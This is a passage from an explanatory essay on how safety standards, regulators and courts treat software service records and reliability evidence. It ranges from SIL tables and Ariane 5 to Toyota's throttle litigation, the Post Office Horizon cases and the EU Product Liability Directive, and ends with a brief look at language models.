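| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4,600 (3,000) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million (30 million) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 46,000 (30,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million (300 million) |
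| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 (300,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion (3 billion) |

Daniels and Tudor's copy of the table has 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a misprint for 4.6 million, because higher confidence cannot require fewer hours.

The table applies the usual formula for a record without failures to the strictest rate in each band. By this table, 350 million hours support SIL 3 at 95% confidence but only SIL 2 at 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood use the most lenient rate in each band, so their table requires a tenth as many hours, and the same record would support SIL 4 at 95% confidence. A manufacturer's claim that its software is "proven to SIL 4" is therefore incomplete without the confidence level and the rate it tried to show.

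Annex D is non-binding guidance, and it restricts its methods to people competent in statistical analysis. Ladkin and Littlewood find it sparse and sometimes misleading, because it does not clearly explain what an engineer must establish before using the table. For example, a function that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, so at first sight its runs are not independent. But engineers can treat it as two parts, one that calculates how fast the temperature is rising and one that acts on the result. The second part stores nothing between runs, so the formula can apply to it. Also, restarting a system does not always clear its memory. Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

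Ladkin and Littlewood also point out that the standard, oddly, sets a reliability target for each safety function but does not require anyone to show that the software meets its share of the target. Instead, it recommends development methods. It also recommends statistical testing, among other methods, for checking the finished system, and does so most strongly at SIL 4, where the required number of tests is largest.

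### Road vehicles

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, allows a formal *proven in use* argument. A manufacturer that makes this argument successfully can skip some of the development steps otherwise required for a part. For each of its four levels, A to D, the 2018 edition sets a limit on how often incidents may occur and a minimum period of service without an incident. For level D, the strictest, the limit is 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour and the minimum is 1.2 billion hours. The minimum is 120 million hours for levels B and C and 12 million for level A. The 350-million-hour record would be long enough for level C but not for level D.

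These periods are shorter than the ones in Annex D because the confidence level is only 70%. A part that caused incidents at exactly the limit would have a 30% chance of causing none over the whole period. At 99% confidence, 1.2 billion incident-free hours would support only a looser limit of 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A popular car model can accumulate these hours quickly. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, three million cars reach 1.2 billion hours in one year. A car counts only if its own observation period is longer than the average yearly operating time of a car. This requirement partly answers Daniels and Tudor's objection that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour, but a leap-year fault could still go unnoticed.

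An incident counts only if the part caused it and someone reports it to the manufacturer, so the result depends on what share of incidents is reported. GAO found only 12% of problems in device makers' central files in 1984. If manufacturers heard of the same share of incidents, 1.2 billion hours with no reported incidents would support an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour at 70% confidence, eight times the limit for level D.

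### Medical devices

Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, a manufacturer cannot use a clean record to argue that a failure is unlikely. The standard, as amended in 2015, has the manufacturer classify software in three steps:

1. Assume that the software fails, with a probability of 1.
2. Work out what harm could follow, counting only safeguards outside the software, such as a separate circuit that cuts off a radiation beam.
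3. If the remaining risk is acceptable, put the software in class A. If it is not, put the software in class B when the possible injury is minor, or class C when someone could die or suffer a serious injury.

The manufacturer can still estimate how likely a software failure is to hurt someone once it happens. For example, a wrong dose on a screen may harm nobody if a nurse always checks it. But the manufacturer cannot multiply this estimate by a tiny probability of software failure, which AECL could have done with the Therac-25.

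In its 2005 guidance on software in medical devices, the FDA said that traditional statistical methods could not determine the probability of a software failure. It told manufacturers to assume that the failure would occur and judge the risk by the severity of the possible harm. The FDA's 2023 replacement guidance asks for fuller documentation if a failure or flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers have to judge that risk before they add any safeguards.

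Under IEC 62304, manufacturers can keep using older software that they did not develop to the standard if they review reports of incidents and near-incidents, assess the risks and deal with important gaps in the evidence. The 350-million-hour service record would help with that review, but it would not move the software from class C to class A.

### Nuclear power

If all the redundant channels of a reactor's protection system run the same program, one fault can disable them together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

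The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how to deal with this in Branch Technical Position 7-19, which it last revised in 2024. Its reviewers expect applicants to assume that a common-cause failure can happen in the most important systems. An applicant can drop the possibility from further analysis on one of three grounds:

- The system contains enough diversity that one fault cannot disable the whole function.
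- The system is simple enough for the applicant to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, and it passes every test.
- The applicant uses another method of preventing such failures that the NRC has approved.

An applicant who cannot meet any of these conditions has to show that the plant would stay within its safety limits despite the failure, or provide a different way of doing the same job, such as a separate automatic system or an operator using separate controls. Since 2023 the NRC has also let applicants use risk analysis to decide how much protection is necessary. A long record without failures is not enough to drop the assumption for an important system, although the NRC lets operating experience support the case for less important ones.

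British regulators make more use of statistics. For computer-based safety systems, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects evidence of how well the supplier developed the system and evidence from *independent confidence-building measures*, which are checks on the finished system by people independent of the supplier. One of these checks is statistical testing, which can confirm the evidence about development but cannot replace it.

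ONR also advises that the claimed rate of common-cause failure should generally be no lower than one failure in 100,000 demands, and often higher for complex systems. A plant that needs more protection must get it from a second, different system, as at Sizewell B.

### Why the rules differ

One reason is that only some machines can stop safely. A reactor protection system has done its main job once it has shut down the reactor, so its backup can be simple. An airliner has to keep flying after a failure, so a backup for its flight controls must be able to fly the aircraft.

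The amount of service history also depends on the number of machines in use. Millions of cars can accumulate a billion hours in a year, but there are only a few hundred power reactors, and their protection systems seldom have to act. If 400 reactors all had the same system and each needed it once a year, they would take more than 11 years to reach 4,600 demands, the number required for SIL 2 at 99% confidence. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests or backups, even if they are willing to accept service history.

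#### The case for a long record

Real use includes conditions that neither the designers nor the testers thought of. Accepting a long record of use also avoids the waste of replacing software that works, which Ladkin's sensor company would otherwise have to do.

But people have to use a product before it has a record, so the first three million drivers bear the risk before the record can show that it is small. Exposing them to that risk is easier to justify when the software has already passed strict development checks, or when a failure would only disable a convenience feature.

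#### The case for a disciplined process

A development process provides evidence before the first flight, when there is no service history. Daniels and Tudor argue that the results of this approach in aviation have been good enough, and they worry about industry pressure to accept commercial and open-source software mainly on its service history. In 2021, a committee at RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, was working on guidance for such software.

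They also describe a 2018 trial that measured how well three checking methods found errors in car software. Researchers planted 48 errors in six functions. Human reviewers found all 48, and so did people using each of two software tools. One of the tools, made by Tudor's company, uses mathematical proof. It also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and its users worked 60% to 80% faster. This result supports a sensitivity of at least 0.94 at 95% confidence, but only for errors like the planted ones. The trial did not measure the failure rate of the finished software.

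Requirements are the weakest part of the process. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software had delayed the braking devices on the wings and engines because it was required to wait until both main wheel struts carried weight. In 2007 another A320 overran a runway in São Paulo. One of its two thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only one thrust lever back into reverse. A requirement kept the reversers from deploying unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. In both accidents the software did what its requirements said, so neither counts against Daniels and Tudor's claim that no airliner has been lost because software failed to implement its requirements correctly.

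#### The case for a backup

Regulators who require a backup do not have to decide how likely the software is to fail. The Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients better than any estimate of the software's failure rate could have.

A backup costs money, needs maintenance and can activate when it should not. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily stops generating electricity, and an infusion pump that stops unnecessarily may harm the patient. If the main system and the backup share a mistaken requirement, both can fail together.

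A simple backup device seems the best choice where it can put the system into a safe state. Where nothing can, as in much of flight control, regulators have to rely more on the development process, and they can use the service record to check whether that reliance was justified.

### When a record stops counting

An operating record normally counts only for the same software in the same use. Daniels and Tudor also require the same hardware, but they would keep data from before a software change if someone can show that the change does not invalidate them. These conditions apply even to a small change or to moving a trusted program to a similar machine, where they can seem excessive. Ariane 5 is an example of almost unchanged software put to a different use, and the Airbus A320 is an example of software that changed while its use stayed the same.

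#### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, and their software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to this software:

1. A routine for aligning the guidance unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had been useful on Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.
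2. The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value became too large, and the conversion failed.
4. The reserve unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later for the same reason.
5. The main computer read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

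The developers had protected four of seven similar values against this kind of error. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the guidance units with Ariane 5's flight path, and such a test would have revealed the problem before launch.

Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 accident as a case where a small change in operational profile had catastrophic results, but the change in speed, which triggered the failure, was not small. Ariane 4 could not reach the speeds that triggered the failure, so no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have tested for it. The reserve unit could have taken over if a part had broken at random, but it had the same fault as the active one. The inquiry board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show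 that it is correct, which is close to the rule for medical devices.

#### The Airbus A320 flight-control computers

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA. According to the notice, the drop probably happened during a switch between two of the aircraft's *elevator aileron computers* (ELACs), which control surfaces on the tail and wings. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries.

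On 28 November Airbus told airlines that ELAC B computers running software version L104 were vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares", according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports an industry estimate of about 6,000 affected aircraft. Most needed to go back to an earlier version of the software.

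One minor incident was enough for the FAA to act because every copy of a program has the same faults. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) gives as its legal ground that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design. The FAA feared that, in the worst case, the computer could move the elevator sharply enough to break up the aircraft. The order covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change.

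##### What could have gone wrong

Software can affect how vulnerable a computer is to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip one bit in a computer's memory or processor. Engineers guard against this mainly with redundant channels that can outvote a corrupted one, but software can provide a second defence. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the other two.

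Two days after the emergency orders, Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, could think of only two ways for a software change to increase the risk. The new version might lack code that protected the old one, or it might accept a wider range of sensor values, giving corrupted data more chances to affect the program. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect its data well enough, but calls this a guess because Airbus had published nothing further by May 2026.

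##### What investigators have found since

The public findings are more tentative than Airbus's first explanation. The NTSB's account, as NTSB Reports reproduces it, describes the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. It does not mention radiation, and the investigation was still open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, also calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention the Sun. Investigators have confirmed that the aircraft pitched down, but they have not publicly confirmed that radiation was the cause or explained what was wrong with L104.

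The regulators stopped relying on L104 without a proven cause. Suppose all 6,000 aircraft had flown 3,000 hours each with it, which is probably generous for a recent release. If such pitch-downs occurred only once in a billion hours, the chance of seeing even one in those 18 million hours would be less than 2%. That makes it hard to attribute the JetBlue incident to bad luck with software that almost never causes such pitch-downs. This does not show that L104 missed the target for catastrophic conditions, because the incident was not catastrophic and nobody knows what share of such incidents would be.

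Airlines that went back to the earlier version, L103+, got software that already had a service record on the same type of aircraft. That record doesn't include hours flown with L104, and it had been poor evidence about L104. EASA's July order keeps the ban on L104 but allows later computers that Airbus has approved for installation. Those computers will start without a service record, so the evidence that they are safe for their first flights has to come from how Airbus and its suppliers developed and tested them.

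## What evidence do investigators and courts accept?

Aviation regulators could ban L104 without proving that it had caused the JetBlue incident. But a court deciding who pays for a crash, or whether someone stole money, has to determine what caused one past event. Software failures often leave no trace, so the court may have to decide without conclusive evidence.

### Toyota's throttle software

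Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Drivers of many makes had complained of *unintended acceleration*, in which a car speeds up when the driver does not want it to. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because pedals could stick or get caught under floor mats. Congress asked whether electronics or software could also cause unintended acceleration, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in engineers from NASA.

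#### What NASA looked for and found

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) concentrates on the 2005 Camry. The engineers wanted to know whether the electronics could open the throttle wide and leave no diagnostic code behind, as many complaints implied. They could think of two ways:

- Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal. Both would have to fall within a precise range of resistance and occur in the right order.
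- The main processor's software could open the throttle while running the rest of the engine normally, without the monitoring system noticing.

The investigators searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, built models of the throttle logic, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. In one faulty pedal, a microscopic whisker of tin had caused a short circuit between the two sensor signals. That could have been the first of the two electrical faults, but the investigators found no sign of the second in customers' cars. They also found no path through the software that would open the throttle by itself.

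NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. But its engineers added that failing to find proof "does not mean it could not occur" and "does not vindicate the system". They considered the system too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration.

Toyota's testing could not have settled the matter either. The company reported 35 million miles of system tests between 2005 and 2010, while owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if every complaint had described a software failure, and the test driving had matched real driving, Toyota would have had only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one in these tests. The chance would have reached 95% only if failures had been about 120 times as common as the complaints. Toyota also reported 11 million hours of tests on separate software modules,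 but these can easily miss a failure that depends on how the modules interact.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often the failure occurred. Of the 426,911 that NHTSA received from 2000 to 2010, reviewers classed 9,698 as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Complaints rose after publicity, and NHTSA saw only some of them. *Update Report* (2014), by Safety Research & Strategies, a firm critical of Toyota, says that the agency had far fewer complaints than Toyota. Complaints did not rise across all Toyota models when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, which is some evidence against a common software failure, but not against a very rare one.

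Inspecting a car after an incident could not rule out a software failure. The 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before an event, and NASA knew of no way to recover what the software had been doing. If a software failure had opened the throttle and disappeared when the driver switched off the engine, an inspector would have found nothing wrong with the car.

#### From "not found" to "cannot occur"

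When the government released the findings in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) still has this statement on its website. Toyota's chief quality officer for North America went further in WardsAuto's *No Faulty Electronics in Toyotas*, describing the throttle system as designed and tested to ensure that real-world acceleration without a command "cannot occur". NASA had said only that it had not found an electronic cause and thought one unlikely.

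#### The Bookout trial

In September 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma. She was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that the trial, in October 2013, was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from software experts about unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

Those experts had access to the source code, which most plaintiffs lack. Toyota had agreed to provide it in 2011. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the Los Angeles Times that the review might need 12 experts, a year and $1.5 million (*Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases*, 2011). Michael Barr, a specialist in software for embedded computers, led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland. His report ran to more than 750 pages.

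Barr explained that the software divided its work into 24 tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. If a single bit of the operating system's data changed, one task could stop while the others continued. Barr said the crash happened because a task he called "Task X", whose work included controlling the throttle, had stopped.

The second expert, Philip Koopman, testified about the design. He said a safe system needs two completely independent parts that check or take over from each other, and that anything they share makes the system unsafe. His example was a jet engine on which one computer could turn off both fuel pumps.

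The jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million and decided it had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013), so no appeal court reviewed the verdict.

#### Possible, occurred, and caused this crash

The testimony was strongest on whether a software failure could open the throttle. Barr described a mechanism, Koopman identified weaknesses in the safeguards, and NASA had never ruled out such a failure.

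It was much harder to show that the failure had ever happened in a customer's car, because the cars could not record it. Even a proven case in another car would not have shown what happened in Bookout's. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says the jury decided that software defects directly caused the crash. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list thought the experts had found plausible ways for software to cause unintended acceleration but no direct link to this crash. An engineer who reviewed the testimony for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that the Task X explanation did not withstand technical scrutiny. He disclosed that several car makers had since hired his company.

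In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The verdict establishes that Toyota was legally responsible for the crash, but it does not measure how often the software failed or provide a recorded example of the failure.

A rare failure may still have caused a particular crash, because the other explanations may be rare too. Suppose that among a million cars each year, drivers pressing the wrong pedal cause nine crashes and software opening the throttle causes one. A given car then has a one-in-a-million chance of a software crash that year, but software causes one in ten of these crashes. Tyre marks or a witness could make software a more or less likely cause in a particular case. For Toyota, nobody knew either rate. NASA accepted that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal but said that nobody could estimate accurately how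 often.

Courts have made some allowance for missing records. Another 2005 Camry case arose from Ida St. John's 2009 crash in Georgia. According to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), a summary of the ruling, the federal judge held that her side did not have to identify one precise defect if the evidence pointed to a malfunction and the car could not record failures. But he excluded testimony about a particular "full-throttle bug" because her side could have tested for it and had not. This distinction seems fair, since a plaintiff's experts can run a test but can't produce data the car never stored.

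Plaintiffs need technical evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) reports on a driver who blamed her crash on a Tesla touchscreen but called no expert. The judge ruled that questions about software and its interaction with the vehicle were beyond an ordinary juror and that "lay testimony or speculation" could not answer them.

### When a manufacturer says there were no earlier accidents

Manufacturers in American product liability cases often want to tell the jury that nobody else has had a similar accident. In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Mfg. Co.* (1985), the Supreme Court of Arizona set out when they may do so.

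Jerry Jones was riding on the running board of a garbage truck when it crushed his leg against a fence. Pak-Mor, which built the truck's compactor, offered its president's testimony that the company had sold thousands of machines with this design over 26 years and had received no report of a similar injury. Until then, Arizona courts had automatically excluded such evidence, although they could admit evidence of earlier accidents.

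The court abolished the automatic exclusion but still refused Pak-Mor's evidence. It reasoned that a witness may know of no accidents either because none happened or because the witness never learned of them. A manufacturer must therefore show that people had used the product often enough in similar conditions, and that the witness would probably have known of any accidents. Pak-Mor had not shown how it would have learned of them. Injured workers might have claimed compensation from their employers' insurance without contacting the manufacturer. There was also evidence of at least one earlier accident, which the court thought might be similar.

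A manufacturer met the test in *Spino v. John S. Tilley Ladder Co* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1997). Louise Spino fell from a household ladder and said that its leg had split. The company's president testified that it had sold more than 100,000 ladders of this type over about a century, and that he knew of no similar claim. The trial judge had examined the company's log of complaints and found it comprehensive, with no report of a split leg on this type of ladder. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to let the jury hear this evidence, and the verdict for the company stood.

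#### Why the legal test resembles the statistical one

In *Forrest v. Beloit*, a case about a paper-mill machine, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed decisions like these and named three things that a manufacturer must usually show. They correspond closely to what a statistician needs:

| What the court asks | Statistical equivalent |
|---|---|
| Similarity: were the other products nearly identical, and did people use them in similar circumstances? | A matching operational profile |
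| Breadth: how many were there, and how much did people use them? | Exposure |
| Awareness: would the manufacturer probably have known of an accident? | Search sensitivity |

Selling many machines without a known accident proves little if the manufacturer would seldom have heard of one. The maker of the machine in *Forrest* had sold similar machines for decades but kept no records of accidents. It relied on two long-serving workers at one mill, who knew of no other accident on the machine there. The court ordered a new trial because the workers' experience did not show what had happened at other mills. It also noted that people who narrowly escape injury may never realise they were in danger.

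Similarity matters for accident statistics as well as for evidence that no accidents occurred. In the New York Appellate Division's *Johns v. Crown Equipment Corporation* (2025), a man injured on a stand-up forklift won a new trial because the manufacturer's expert had used accident figures for all "industrial truck and tractor operators", a category too broad to reveal much about stand-up forklifts. Courts can also require plaintiffs to show similarity. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the court required the plaintiffs to give, for each earlier crash they called similar, the car's model, the type of collision and whether Tesla's Autopilot was on.

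But courts set no minimum exposure. Several of the records that the Third Circuit listed were enough to put before a jury, although they differed enormously in what they could prove. If the manufacturers would have heard of every accident, the bounds at 95% confidence would be:

| Product | Units without a known similar accident | Highest share of units that could have such an accident |
|---|---|---|
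| Wood saw | 87 | 1 in 30 |
| Satellite dish | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Household ladder | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Honda cars with the disputed feature | 1.9 million | 1 in 630,000 |

The bound for the ladders is probably too favourable. Nobody established how long the company had kept its log, and customers whose ladders split without hurting them may have thrown them away without complaining. If one in ten customers whose ladders failed had complained, the bound would be about 1 in 3,300. The Pennsylvania court left it to the other side to expose such weaknesses in cross-examination, but the Spinos' lawyer had not tried. A jury that hears "100,000 ladders" without an estimate of how many failures would have been reported can easily mistake the record for proof that the ladder is safe.

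The Arizona court also reasoned that if judges admitted evidence of earlier accidents but never of their absence, manufacturers would be better off not knowing what happened to their products. Under the new rule, a company that surveys its customers and investigates complaints can use the results in its own defence. The court limited the rule to faulty designs, because a manufacturing flaw in one unit is not evidence about the others. The rule suits software well in this respect, since every copy of a version contains the same faults. Some courts reject evidence of an accident-free record in certain cases. According to FindLaw, Colorado's Supreme Court has barred it where liability depends on the product's condition rather than on what the manufacturer knew.

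### The Post Office Horizon cases

In the British Horizon cases, the organisation that relied on the software was also the accuser, and many of the defendants went to prison.

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The technology company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built it. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. If Horizon recorded more cash than was in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of those prosecutions itself.

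#### What the Post Office said

The Post Office maintained for years that Horizon was robust. Many subpostmasters recall its staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble, which at best meant that the speaker knew of no other reports. In 2015 the Post Office also stated publicly that it was impossible for either it or Fujitsu to change transactions once a branch had recorded them.

At the 2010 trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra, the prosecutor told the jury that Misra would have been aware of any computer problem. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Around that time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a fault that had affected about 60 branches. It removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but not from the central records, so the subpostmaster believed that the accounts balanced. A note of the discussion included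 a warning that news of the fault could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data.

#### The known error log

Fujitsu's support staff kept a *known error log* with thousands of entries describing problems and how to deal with them. An entry showed which kinds of failure had happened, what signs they left and where to look for more, but it did not prove that a fault had caused a loss at a particular branch. A subpostmaster who had never heard of the log could not ask for the relevant entry. When 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, it at first resisted disclosing the log, arguing among other things that the log was not relevant.

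A targeted search of older data can uncover earlier cases of a fault. In October 2015, Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash delivery to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. When Fujitsu searched for the same pattern in older data, it found 112 suspected cases at 88 branches over the previous five years. Staff had corrected most of these at the time, but nobody had recognised the common cause.

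#### The 2019 judgment

In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found that the 2010 version was better but still had a significant number of bugs, and that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust. He also found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

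The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, estimated the number and effects of Horizon's bugs and calculated that they were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. The judge rejected the calculation because he did not accept its assumptions. Such an argument can also mislead when its inputs are right, just as the rarity of throttle failures cannot settle the cause of one crash. Suppose a bug creates a large shortfall in one set of monthly accounts in 100,000, and theft does so equally often. A bug will almost never cause a large shortfall in a given month's accounts, but when there is a large shortfall, a bug is as likely to have caused it as theft.

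The judgment did not decide that every shortfall came from a bug, or that Horizon had caused Misra's. The prosecution in a criminal case has to prove guilt, and it could not do that with unreliable figures and undisclosed evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest.

### Should courts presume that computers work?

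Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed this section on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable only if the defendant first produces such evidence.

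The Law Commission relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data. Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas dispute this in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020). They argue that any large program contains faults and can produce correct results for years before producing a wrong one that looks just as plausible. The standard in both section 69 and the presumption, that the computer was "working properly", therefore makes little sense. A court needs to know how likely a fault is to have affected the record in dispute.

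Convictions that rely on the presumption can also make it seem better supported. A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Each conviction then made it easier to say that no court had found anything wrong with Horizon. AECL's assurance to Yakima about the Therac-25 had a similar effect.

#### The case for keeping some presumption

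Almost every criminal trial now involves messages, bank records or camera footage. If prosecutors had to prove that every device behind these was reliable, simple cases would become slow and expensive, and defendants could exploit faults that did not affect the evidence. In *DPP v McKeown*, a lower court rejected a breath-testing machine's alcohol reading because its clock was wrong by more than an hour. The House of Lords restored the conviction in 1997 because the clock had no effect on the measurement. Section 69 was also a weak safeguard, since the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no technical training to vouch for a shop's tills in *R v Shephard* (1993).

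Presuming that a computer worked correctly is least risky when other evidence supports its record. If two phones and a network operator all have the same message, a fault in one phone is unlikely to explain it. In many Horizon cases, the computer's figure was the only evidence that any money was missing, so by presuming the figure was correct, the court presumed what the prosecution had to prove.

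*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall, Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby, Thomas and others, proposes a compromise. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, its security problems and how its owners manage changes. If these records were missing or raised real doubt, that party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. Most routine evidence would avoid a lengthy dispute, and defendants would get access to documents like the known error log. But this would work only if the organisation kept its records honestly, and they would not yet include a new kind of failure.

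#### Reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It acknowledged that the rule needed review after Horizon, but wanted any change to exclude everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. That exclusion may be hard to define, because software also processes photographs and extracts messages from phones. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed changing the presumption in the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act, but the Act became law in June 2025 without her change.

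### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU has addressed the same imbalance for people who sue over defective products. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

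Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps them in two stages. First, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence, such as 280,000 lines of code, in an understandable form.

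In the second stage, the court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of harm, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

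A driver whose car sped up by itself would not automatically benefit from the rule on obvious malfunctions. The manufacturer could reply that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, so the driver would first have to show that the car had malfunctioned. The rule on excessive difficulty is more promising, since the driver could argue that the car had recorded nothing and that the software was too complex for anyone to reconstruct the failure.

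The directive would have done little to help the subpostmasters, even if Britain were still in the EU. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, and it doesn't change the rules of evidence in criminal trials.

A manufacturer could still try to rebut a presumption with a long record of no known failures, and national courts would have to decide how much that record proves. Being unaware of any failure is not a defence in itself. In countries that keep the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects, the manufacturer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

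## Does the same reasoning hold for deployed AI systems?

The EU's directive treats AI systems as software, and AI developers report clean records much as the makers of throttles and infusion pumps do. The arithmetic for a clean record is the same, but AI systems often don't meet the conditions under which it is valid.

A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is a program that continues a text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. A deterministic program handles a given input correctly either every time or never, but for a language model each input has its own chance of failure. Averaging these chances over the inputs that occur in real use still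 gives a failure rate, so the same arithmetic works despite the random sampling.

A bigger problem is that AI models have no specification. Developers train a model on examples, and a rule such as "give no dangerous advice" is too vague for a mathematical proof. Users can also type anything and attach files or web pages. A developer therefore can't use proof or exhaustive testing to show that a model will never give dangerous advice.

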